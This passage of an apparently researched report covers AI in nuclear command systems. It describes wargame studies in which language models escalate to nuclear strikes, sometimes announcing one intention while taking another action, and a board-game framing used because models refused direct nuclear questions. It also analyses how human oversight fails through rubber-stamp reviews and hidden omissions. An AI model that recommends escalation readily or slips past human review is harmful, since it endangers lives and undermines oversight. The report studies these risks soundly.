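Neuman also insisted on a human in the loop, because AI is only as good as its data and someone must make sure the data are right. It is hard to see how this would work for routing, because an operator who cannot tell which route is safe cannot usefully check the software's choice. The danger of a bad route is limited, however, because the crew that receives an order checks its codes. A wrong route could delay or lose a valid order but should not create a false one. There is no equivalent check on a wrong recommendation about how to respond to an attack.

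Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, wants similar tools: AI that flags signs of change before a human analyst would notice them, and decision-support and wargaming tools that can model missions quickly. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that he also said the United States is "not where we need to be yet" in putting new technology into use, because programmes fail to mature and agencies keep intelligence to themselves. He said AI would not replace people for key decisions.

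These officers were describing what they want, so their speeches don't show what they already have. War on the Rocks (2026) asked Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had written about AI and nuclear stability two years earlier, how far the work had progressed. They replied that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work continues on some uses, such as cybersecurity for NC3, but the department is concentrating on AI for conventional planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The public record supports them. Maven is in wide use, while the evidence for AI in nuclear decision support consists mostly of speeches and testimony. However, a classified programme could leave no public trace.

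### Early wargames with language models

Large language models are the most likely basis for a tool that writes options or recommends one. Researchers have been putting these models into simulated crises since 2024.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had several language models run invented nations in a wargame. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and some started arms races that in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

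*Human vs. Machine*, by Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national-security experts the same year, using a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options. Later researchers describe the result differently. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, writes that the models were significantly more aggressive than the people. Jensen and colleagues write only that models can be more aggressive and that their answers shift when the scenario changes. The second description is safer to rely on because it matches the wording that other researchers quote from *Human vs. Machine*.

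These experiments are now mainly of historical interest because developers have since replaced the models several times. Newer studies can partly answer two questions they raised: whether escalation results from the design of the models or of the game, and whether a model gives the same advice when a scenario is repeated.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three AI models (Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, one with more nuclear weapons and the other with a far larger army.

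In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, then announced an intention and chose an action. The action did not have to match the stated intention. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender through diplomatic protests and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the opponent's cities. Payne gave each action a number for scoring but showed the models only descriptions in words. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident, in which the simulation replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one without telling the opponent that the change was unintended.

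In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side escalated to the level of a limited nuclear strike or beyond. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender.

| Model | Games at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
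|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

The wins leave out the games that models played against themselves.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when games ended at a fixed turn. Without that deadline, it usually held back and lost, reaching the level of nuclear use in only one of six games. With the deadline, it reached that level every time. Its opponents often failed to predict this. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but it forecast only another threat and then lost to a full nuclear attack.

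All-out nuclear war occurred three times in the simulations. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which a simulated accident escalated to all-out war. GPT-5.2 had described its action in one of these cases as "strictly limited to military targets".

The rules explain some of this. In each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the difference in escalation, and enough territory won the game. A model that made a concession would therefore usually lose ground, so the absence of concessions is evidence about the scoring as well as the models. The scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, the models were told that an enemy strike was imminent and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they were told that defeat would mean the destruction of the regime and that "all options must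 be considered". All three nuclear wars took place in those two scenarios.

The headline figure may slightly overstate how many games involved an actual nuclear strike, because it counts threats against cities as nuclear use. Two of the actions above a limited nuclear strike on Payne's scale are such threats.

The effect of deadlines is the most important result for a real crisis, where time is nearly always short, but the evidence for it is thin. If deadlines made no difference, a gap at least as large as GPT-5.2's none out of four and six out of eight would still occur by chance about 6% of the time. The deadlines also came with different scenarios, as Payne acknowledges, so the threat of destruction may have mattered more than the time limit. Still, anyone testing a model for use in a crisis should test it under time pressure, because a model that seems restrained without a deadline may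 behave very differently with one.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

The benchmark, from researchers at CSIS and the company Scale AI, is much larger than Payne's tournament. It asks models to recommend an action to a government, which is a more realistic job than playing its leader. Two specialists in international relations wrote the 151 scenarios, and a third person checked each one. Seventy-six scenarios concern escalation. Arms control, non-proliferation (stopping another state's nuclear programme) and proliferation (deciding whether to build one's own nuclear weapons) have 25 each.

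The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by varying which country acts and adding sentences that raise the stakes. They gave each prompt to each of eight models five times and collected 380,560 answers. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, so the results cover these versions and not the companies' current products.

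In one escalation scenario, China has used conventional weapons to destroy half of the American nuclear arsenal during a war. The model can recommend no escalatory action, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Gemini recommended a nuclear threat in one run. Its reasoning was that a nuclear first strike would be disproportionate, while anything weaker than a nuclear threat might not show how serious the danger was.

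In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of their answers. Almost all of these were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, and Claude never did. But Gemini also chose not to escalate more often than any other model, in 58% of its answers.

Jensen and colleagues think tools that suggest nuclear threats this readily could help make such threats seem normal. But they have no expert answers to the same questions, so nobody knows whether 8% or 23% is too high. If an enemy had just destroyed half of a country's nuclear weapons, many human advisers might recommend a nuclear threat too.

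All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in at least one run and a non-nuclear option in another. Some of this inconsistency arose because the researchers shuffled the order of the options each time and left the models' randomness at a setting that allows answers to vary. Engineers could reduce the randomness to make a model's answers more consistent, but the repeated answer could still be a bad one.

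If a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of runs of a certain question, an officer who asks once has an 80% chance of not seeing that recommendation. If five officers each ask once, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them sees it, and he may believe that he has found something the others missed. An officer who already favours a threat could also keep asking until the model recommended one.

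The most consistent model, Gemini, also recommended nuclear use most often. DeepSeek's high rate of nuclear recommendations came largely from its inconsistency, since 78% of them were responses to prompts for which it also gave non-nuclear recommendations.

The share of nuclear options varied widely with the country the model advised. Averaged over the models, it was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Some of this may reflect real policy. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and in a smaller check a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The differences may also reflect how people write about North Korea in the models' training data. The benchmark cannot separate these explanations. An American analyst who asked a model to play North Korea in a wargame would therefore be unable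 to tell from the answer whether it exaggerated the danger.

Framing had a smaller effect. The researchers added one sentence saying the situation threatened the country's survival and another raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased the share of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, and had no significant effect on the other five models. When the second sentence mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's share changed significantly. Officers write sentences like these in real briefings, so even an effect of four points deserves attention.

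A model's results in one area poorly predicted its results in another. Claude was among the least forceful models in escalation but refused arms-control cooperation more often than five of the other seven. On proliferation, at least 99% of each model's answers opposed building nuclear weapons. The non-proliferation results are open to doubt because an example printed in the paper labels a military operation "no intervention" and doing nothing "high intervention". If that is more than a printing mistake, some of those results could be reversed. It would not affect the escalation figures.

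The five fixed options may also have pushed models towards answers they would not otherwise have given. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all four areas, most of the alternatives the models proposed were close to a listed option but with conditions attached, such as diplomacy with a threat held in reserve. Human advisers would often give that kind of answer, which a multiple-choice test cannot record.

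### The same model in different tests

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine language models each advise a country in the last round of a board game. The country has nuclear weapons, the opponent has none and cannot retaliate, and a launch guarantees victory. The instructions do not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent presented the scenario as a game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

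Here GPT-5.2 launched in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on the scenario and the language of the prompt. In the benchmark, the same model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 showed similar contrasts between the two tests. A model that fires in a board game with no victims and no retaliation, but almost never recommends firing in a realistic crisis, may simply be responding to the task it is given in each test. A figure such as "launches 98% of the time" therefore describes a model's behavior in a particular test, and quoting it without identifying the test misleads readers.

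Smaller changes, such as the language of the prompt, also affected how often the model launched. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning the game, it launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. Touchent then told the model which language to reason in. With an English prompt, it launched 93% of the time when reasoning in English was requested and 37% when Japanese was. With both the prompt and the reasoning in Japanese, it launched 7% of the time.

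Touchent attributes the effect to the language the model reasons in, not the language of the question. The drop from 37% to 7% suggests that the question's language also matters, at least when the model reasons in Japanese. Touchent also suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on victims, which is plausible but untested. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language, so changing the language is not a general remedy.

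Adding an instruction to think, reason and write in English raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%. This result is more worrying for a military user, because an engineer might put such a line in a tool's settings to make its output easier to read, without suspecting that it could change the advice.

### What the tests can tell a military buyer

One objection to Payne's games is that nobody proposes to give a language model the role it had in them. Payne agrees, and says he is interested in how models reason and in simulation as a way to study crises. The objection applies less to the benchmark, in which the model advises and someone else decides. A tool that drafted options for a president within minutes, as Cotton wants, would have a similar role.

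Such a tool would still differ from the models in these tests. Engineers would give it military doctrine, current intelligence and perhaps a list of approved options, and they could instruct it never to suggest nuclear use. Staff officers would question its suggestions and reject the worst ones. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model set up this way may behave differently and needs its own tests. The 8% to 23% range is therefore a poor estimate of how often a real tool would recommend a nuclear threat.

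The sensitivity to wording is more likely to carry over to a working tool, because it appeared in different forms in all three studies and because such a tool would read far more text than a test prompt contains. A buyer could easily check for it by giving the tool the same intelligence in several phrasings, several times each, and seeing whether the advice changes.

Supervision helps most with recommendations, since a president can reject a nuclear strike that he thinks is mad. It helps less with summaries, because nobody can overrule an omission they do not know about. Suppose a model condenses 200 reports on the 12 launchers into one page and leaves out the note about the annual exercise. Even if every sentence on the page is true and the page recommends nothing, the president will think the launchers are more threatening than they are. Payne's and Touchent's studies and the benchmark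 measured what models choose, but not what they leave out. Yet Cotton and Correll asked for something closer to processing intelligence than to choosing a response. Researchers could test for omissions by hiding a similar note among hundreds of reports and counting how often models include it in their summaries.

Researchers would also need to give the benchmark's scenarios to human staff, because officers forget things, disagree with each other and change their minds when someone rephrases a question. Without that comparison, nobody will know whether five officers would agree on more than 43% of the scenarios.

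## Human control: what governments have promised

The generals who want AI in nuclear planning also say that a person will always make the final decision. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made or endorsed some version of that promise. Some versions cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while others also cover the information used to make it.

### In, on and out of the loop

A system with a human in the loop cannot take an action until that person authorises it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself and the person can only stop it. A human is out of the loop if nobody has a chance to intervene.

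Suppose an air-defence battery detects an incoming missile. An officer who must press a button before the battery fires is in the loop. An officer who has ten seconds to press "stop" before it fires is on the loop. If the officer faints, the battery fires only in the second case.

These terms describe a person's control over one action, not over a whole system. In nuclear command, a president could be in the loop for a launch, an operator on the loop for routing the order, and nobody in the loop when a program discards a radar track. "A human in the loop" therefore means little until a government specifies the action. The Pentagon's 2012 definition, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, requires a person to select specific targets and authorise the attack on them. Officials wrote it for weapons, and it is hard to apply to a program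 that summarises intelligence.

### What each government has promised

The Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons, has collected most of these statements.

| Country | Central wording | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Report to a treaty conference, May 2026 |
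| Britain | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 |
| France | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Joint paper with Britain and the United States, August 2022 |
| Russia | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Report to the same conference, 2026 (unofficial translation) |
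| China | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Joint affirmation with the United States, November 2024 |
| India | "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" | Speech at the United Nations, October 2026 |
| Pakistan | Support for "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Comment to the United Nations on military AI |

India's sentence comes from News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). In February, India's foreign secretary had said that such decisions "will remain under human control", which is closer to a promise than saying they "should".

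In its comment, Pakistan praises a principle that other states have adopted and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it, but does not directly describe its own practice. However, Pakistan, the United States, Britain and France all endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul. The blueprint calls for human control of all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions.

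In a November 2025 white paper, China added that humans must bear ultimate responsibility and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control. This wording covers more weapons than the 2024 sentence but is vaguer about what people must control.

Russia's wording is the hardest to test because a "decisive role" could mean that a person approves each launch or that leaders approve the rules a machine would follow to launch. Russia has also opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that the phrase has no clear definition in international law. That criticism is fair, but Russia's own wording is no clearer.

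Israel and North Korea have made no comparable promise. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so it cannot easily promise to keep them under human control. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces calls for an automatic and immediate strike if an attack endangers its command system, but does not specify whether officers or machines would launch the strike.

### The decision and the actions around it

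The United States first made its promise in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. A year earlier, a national commission on AI had recommended that nuclear states affirm that only people can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, who had worked for the commission, proposed a similar statement after moving to the White House. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former officials, he recalls that people at the Pentagon found the idea odd. In his account, the sentence got into the review almost because they had more important things to argue about.

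In that sentence, the government promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. Informing a decision could include judging a warning, summarising intelligence and preparing options. Executing it includes sending the order and launching the missiles. The government has not published a definition of "critical". The 2026 American report left the word out, which would make the promise wider if read literally, but the omission may just be an abbreviation.

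The joint affirmation by Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 16 November 2024 covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House official for arms control, told ChinaTalk that the United States had worked on it for a couple of years. He considers it a win that both governments included the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting, but he would not call the affirmation an agreement. The two governments did not define human control or arrange any way to check it. According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear-armed states are not holding talks on how to put the principle into practice.

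The United States also narrowed its own declaration on responsible military use of AI. A 2023 draft included the wider wording on informing and executing decisions, but the published version omits it, according to *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) by Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association.

### What American law requires

Congress wrote part of the promise into law in Section 1638 of the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*). Lawmakers endorsed the careful use of AI in early warning networks, secure communications and planning. They also made it American policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" in three areas: how weapons systems function, how crews validate messages from their commanders, and the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive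 human actions".

Vaddi thinks this could go further than the Biden–Xi sentence, because people other than the president would also have to act. For example, if a president let a regional commander use several short-range nuclear weapons, the commander would have to be in the loop too.

The section is weaker on how a president reaches a decision, because the principle it protects concerns executing a president's decisions and it sets no limit on software that recommends one. It also creates no penalty or inspection. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement by Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the provision, nonetheless describes it as ensuring that final authorisation stays under human control.

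The 2026 act added general oversight of military AI. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) describes provisions that give Congress more information about autonomous weapons and require the Pentagon to develop a framework for assessing its major AI systems. These provisions could affect tools used in nuclear command, but they don't specify who must approve a launch.

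The Senate committee's draft of the 2027 act contains a stricter rule. It would prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting too, so the draft would allow software to select the targets in a strike option as long as a person decided to launch it.

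The draft is not yet law. The House passed its own version by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, after a Senate vote to begin debate had failed, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The bill's contents were still undecided on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include limits.

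On 5 June President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, and told it to remove unnecessary barriers to deploying AI quickly, according to Small Wars Journal. An administration can rewrite a directive without Congress, but not a law, so the Senate's attempt to put similar requirements into law would matter even if it changed nothing at first.

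### Votes at the United Nations and the failed treaty conference

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, which Mexico had proposed. United Nations records show 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic voted against it. China abstained, so none of the five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers supported the resolution (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*).

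Four governments that had promised human control voted against the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution that demands such control and quotes the British and French promise in its preamble. The resolution applies this demand to command, control and communications systems as a whole, not only to the decision to launch. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies ensuring that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to inform international forums voluntarily about how they carry out those policies. A government could sincerely intend to keep a person in charge of launches and still refuse to discuss its warning software. The resolution is not legally binding, so the states that voted against it faced few consequences beyond criticism.

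The United States opposed a broader resolution on military AI, though it had voted for a similar text a year earlier. The resolution passed in committee by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the US delegation warned of a path towards "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology.

That resolution led to the first UN meeting devoted to military AI and international security, held in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare (2026) describes the meeting in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. Kimball calls the discussions inconclusive.

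The NPT's members had another chance in the spring, when they met to review the treaty. The United States and Russia submitted the promises quoted in the table, and France referred to its commitment from 2022. But the conference ended in May without an agreed document, as the previous two had. Kimball blames the five recognised nuclear powers for removing passages that would have committed them to disarmament negotiations. The promises on AI therefore remain in separate national reports, each with its own wording.

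On 4 December 2026, 75 states that have joined a treaty banning nuclear weapons called on every nuclear-armed state to keep its weapons under human control. No nuclear power attended the conference that issued the appeal, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*.

### Three decisions with a human in the loop

Suppose a president in a crisis receives five options for responding, in an order chosen by AI, reads them and picks the first. This satisfies the Biden–Xi sentence, because a person decided. It would also satisfy the Senate draft.

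The wider American wording is harder to apply. Ranking the responses helps inform the decision, so someone should be in the loop for it. If an officer checks the ranking and approves the page before the president sees it, the government could claim to have kept its promise. But the promise does not specify what the officer must review, so the officer might check only that each response is feasible, and not whether the software left out the option to wait.

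Suppose a satellite reports a missile launch, but a radar that should be able to see the missile reports nothing. Software classifies the radar as faulty and removes its report from the display. The president orders a strike, believing that no sensor has contradicted the warning. A human made the decision, so the narrow promise has been kept, but the president never saw the most important evidence against the strike.

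The wider wording seems to forbid this, since removing the report was critical to informing the decision. But a warning system discards thousands of items a month, and nobody could authorise each removal in advance. Officials would have to specify which removals need approval, such as removing any report from a working radar that contradicts satellite data. Without such a rule, they might discover only after the strike that a removal was critical. Conventional software can hide a report just as effectively, so a promise limited to AI would address only part of the problem.

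Suppose that in another crisis, a program reports with high confidence that an attack is under way. An officer has eight seconds to confirm the assessment before it goes to the president, and does so. The officer is a human in the loop by the usual definition, because the assessment would not have reached the president without that confirmation, but eight seconds is too short to call a radar site or read the underlying data.

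None of the seven governments' statements sets a minimum time for a person to review the software's output or lists what information that person must be able to see. "Meaningful human control", the phrase Pakistan uses and Russia rejects, is meant to rule out approval given without enough time or information, but it would need such details to be enforceable. More time would help only if people used it to correct the software, which they often fail to do.

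The two officers in a launch crew take positive human actions when they compare codes and turn their keys. Their job is to establish that the order is genuine, not to judge the president's reasons for it, so they could do it perfectly and still launch missiles because of a false warning.

### Perimeter and retaliation approved in advance

A leader could also make the decision before the attack happens. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system for this called Perimeter, often nicknamed "Dead Hand". It was meant to ensure retaliation even if an American strike killed the Soviet leadership.

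*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how the Soviet system reportedly worked. Once someone had switched it on, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for evidence of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found any, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If there was none, it treated the leaders as dead and transferred launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

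In this version, a machine determined who could launch, but a person still had to do it. Other descriptions present Perimeter as more automatic. McGuire calls it an automated decision system, and even Schwartz and Horowitz use it in their abstract as an example of automated launch, although the mechanism they describe leaves the last step to an officer. There is good evidence that the Soviet Union deployed such a system, but the public record does not settle whether it could ever launch without an officer. It is also not publicly known how the system works today or whether Russia has added AI to it.

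Whether Perimeter is compatible with Russia's promise depends on which human decision counts. Russian officials could argue that the leader made the decision by switching the system on, and that the officer in the bunker made a second human judgement. If no officer were involved, they could still cite the decision of the leader, who might have acted hours earlier on a mistaken warning. The American act's phrase "positive human actions" is stricter because it requires a person to carry out the decision. A fully automatic Perimeter would not meet that requirement.

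A less extreme form of advance approval could appear in American forces. Vaddi describes a scenario in which a president approves one strike option, and autonomous weapons already in the region then find and attack the targets. No American nuclear weapon works this way now. If one did, the president would have decided to use nuclear weapons without approving, or perhaps even knowing, every target.

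### The case for automatic retaliation

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need a "dead hand", an automated response based on AI, because hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles might let an enemy destroy the command system before a president could retaliate. The idea is that an enemy would have less reason to strike if it knew retaliation was certain.

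Such a system could even make a leader more patient. A president who fears that waiting will make retaliation impossible may launch on a warning that turns out to be false. If a dead hand guaranteed retaliation, the president could wait for the first explosion.

McGuire replies that the United States would gain little. The country has already planned for a president's death, and he is confident that its officers would carry out a valid order. He thinks Russia has Perimeter because its leaders trust their personnel less. McGuire is a former American official judging Russian motives, and fear of a strike that kills the leadership is enough to explain Perimeter.

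The greater danger is that the conditions for retaliation could arise without an attack. If one of the Soviet Union's own warheads had accidentally exploded near Moscow, it could have produced radiation, a tremor and a pressure wave, and cut communications. Perimeter's sensors would have measured all of this correctly. Someone in the bunker might have wondered why there was only one explosion, but a fully automatic system could have accounted for this only if its designers had anticipated it years before.

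### Whether automation makes threats more believable

Schwartz and Horowitz are more worried about a government that uses automation to attack a neighbour and keep others from helping. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is usually hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can win, because the other driver knows that only one of them can still swerve. Handing the launch decision to a computer might make a nuclear threat believable in the same way.

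Three survey experiments tested this. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which President Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. He does not mention nuclear weapons in the ambiguous version, but in the two explicit versions he threatens to launch at least one at the first sign that NATO has ignored the warning. One explicit version leaves the launch to Putin, and the other leaves it to an AI system that intelligence agencies confirm is switched on.

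| Participants | Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Did it make people less willing to defy the threat? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the British public, 2023 | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes |
| About 1,060 members of the British public, 2024 | Yes | No statistically significant difference |
| 117 members of the British parliament, 2024 | No statistically significant difference | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |

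These figures compare the automated threat with the explicit threat under Putin's control. The first experiment had the most favourable wording because it included a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The researchers removed that sentence from the two later experiments.

Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first experiment, the share of people who thought nuclear use more likely than not rose from 35% after the ambiguous warning to 56% after an explicit nuclear threat. Support for defying the threat fell from 54% to 45%.

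The result for members of parliament is the most relevant to real policy. They put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5% when Putin controlled the launch and 39.1% when a computer did, yet the share willing to defy the computer was 9 points lower, a difference of about ten people. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated system, or may have thought it would give them a better excuse for backing down. The experiment did not test either explanation.

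*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) later summarised the study as showing that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. That is accurate for the first experiment but oversimplifies the other two, and the politicians did not find the automated threat significantly more credible.

The scenario also told participants as a fact that the system was on. A real government would have to convince its enemy of that, and that it could not switch the system off. This would be a serious difficulty, because nobody outside Russia could inspect the software for a hidden off switch. Leaders who wrongly doubted that the system was on might defy the threat.

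Automation might also frighten people in ways the threatening government would not want. In the first experiment, it raised the perceived risk of an accidental launch by more than 13 points, although the politicians saw no significant difference. Explicit nuclear threats of both kinds also increased public support for military spending. Schwartz and Horowitz, who do not recommend automated launch, want governments to prepare for an adversary that tries it. They suggest international limits on AI in nuclear command as one response.

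### Whether the promise should go further

Critics of the current promises accept that a person must authorise nuclear use but think this requirement does not remove most of the danger. Kimball calls the principle necessary but "woefully insufficient" in the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026). A president could keep full authority to decide while relying on corrupted data, a misleading summary or a list of responses written by an algorithm.

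Kimball's concern is partly about the present. He quotes Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, telling Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission of analysing large amounts of data. Correll does not specify in the quoted statement whether any of this work supports nuclear warning, but his words suggest that the command has gone from wanting AI for analysis to using it.

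Kimball wants governments to keep AI used in early warning physically disconnected from launch systems. He would ban AI from selecting nuclear targets, including when planners revise a strike during a war. He also wants nuclear states to give an international group of experts regular reports on the AI they use and the precautions they take.

McGuire defends a narrower promise. He considers "no AI in NC3" a serious misreading of the original proposal, because AI could greatly improve early warning and detection. He thinks reserving the first decision to use nuclear weapons for the president has little downside beyond a few very stressful minutes. He finds it much harder to draw clear lines elsewhere, because weapons will become more automated and commanders will delegate many decisions once a nuclear war has begun. For now, he would probably accept only one further prohibition, on fully autonomous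 nuclear weapons.

A short promise is also easier for governments to agree on. China rarely agrees to statements on nuclear policy, and it might never have accepted a text that required it to describe its warning software. Vaddi notes that governments keep their military use of AI secret, which makes even the existing promise hard to check.

Kimball and McGuire disagree mainly about the software used between warning and launch, which selects targets and prepares options. They disagree less than their language suggests, since Kimball does not propose removing AI from early warning and McGuire does not want it connected to a launch button. Vaddi sees a benefit in using AI to select targets, because in a nuclear war it could identify those that other strikes had already destroyed, so that a president did not attack them again. But the same program could drop a target from the list by mistake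 or add the wrong one, and a president with a few minutes to decide would have little chance of noticing.

Rivals would find it difficult to verify each other's compliance with a ban on AI targeting, since a software update could violate the ban without visibly changing a missile or command post. A government could still ban AI targeting in its own forces and have its own inspectors check the software, as part of the fail-safe reviews that some experts recommend. The United States would not need China's consent to define "critical", set a minimum time for approvals or require that a president see every sensor report that contradicts a warning.

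## Automation bias and algorithm aversion

A person in the loop makes a system safer only by rejecting its wrong outputs and accepting its correct ones. People fail at both. Automation bias is relying too much on the machine, and algorithm aversion is rejecting its output when it is right or more reliable than one's own judgement.

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, someone acts on wrong advice, as when a crew fires at a friendly aircraft that the software has mislabelled as a missile. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because no alert came, as staff reportedly did before the Minab strike when they expected Maven to flag outdated records.

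An officer relies too heavily on software when they ignore evidence that would have exposed an error, or skip a check they had time to make. A single mistake isn't enough to show this, because an officer who follows software that is right 99 times in 100 will also follow it the one time it is wrong, and may still do better than a colleague who keeps second-guessing it.

### Why rare errors are hard to catch

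A 2016 research review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. One likely reason is that checks on a very accurate system almost never find an error. If software is wrong once in 10,000 outputs and an officer reviews 100 a day, the officer will see an error about once in 100 working days. On the other 99 days, the checks change nothing and the officer gets no practice at recognising a wrong output.

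Boredom makes this worse. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked researchers how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley (2017) worked with the Patriot air defence system as an Army psychologist for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, he considers it unrealistic to expect people to watch a reliable machine closely for long periods.

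More accurate software can be the better choice even if reviewers miss a larger share of its errors. If its error rate falls from 1% to 0.01% while the share of errors that reviewers miss rises from 10% to 90%, the expected number of uncaught errors in 10,000 outputs falls from 10 to 0.9. But an official who assumed that reviewers would still miss only 10% would expect 0.1, one-ninth of the true figure.

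### The nine-country experiment

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how readily people defer to AI on a simple military task. It surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's.

After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant played ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, a "team member", described as a human analyst or an AI algorithm, then gave its own identification, and the participant could keep or change their first answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was correct.

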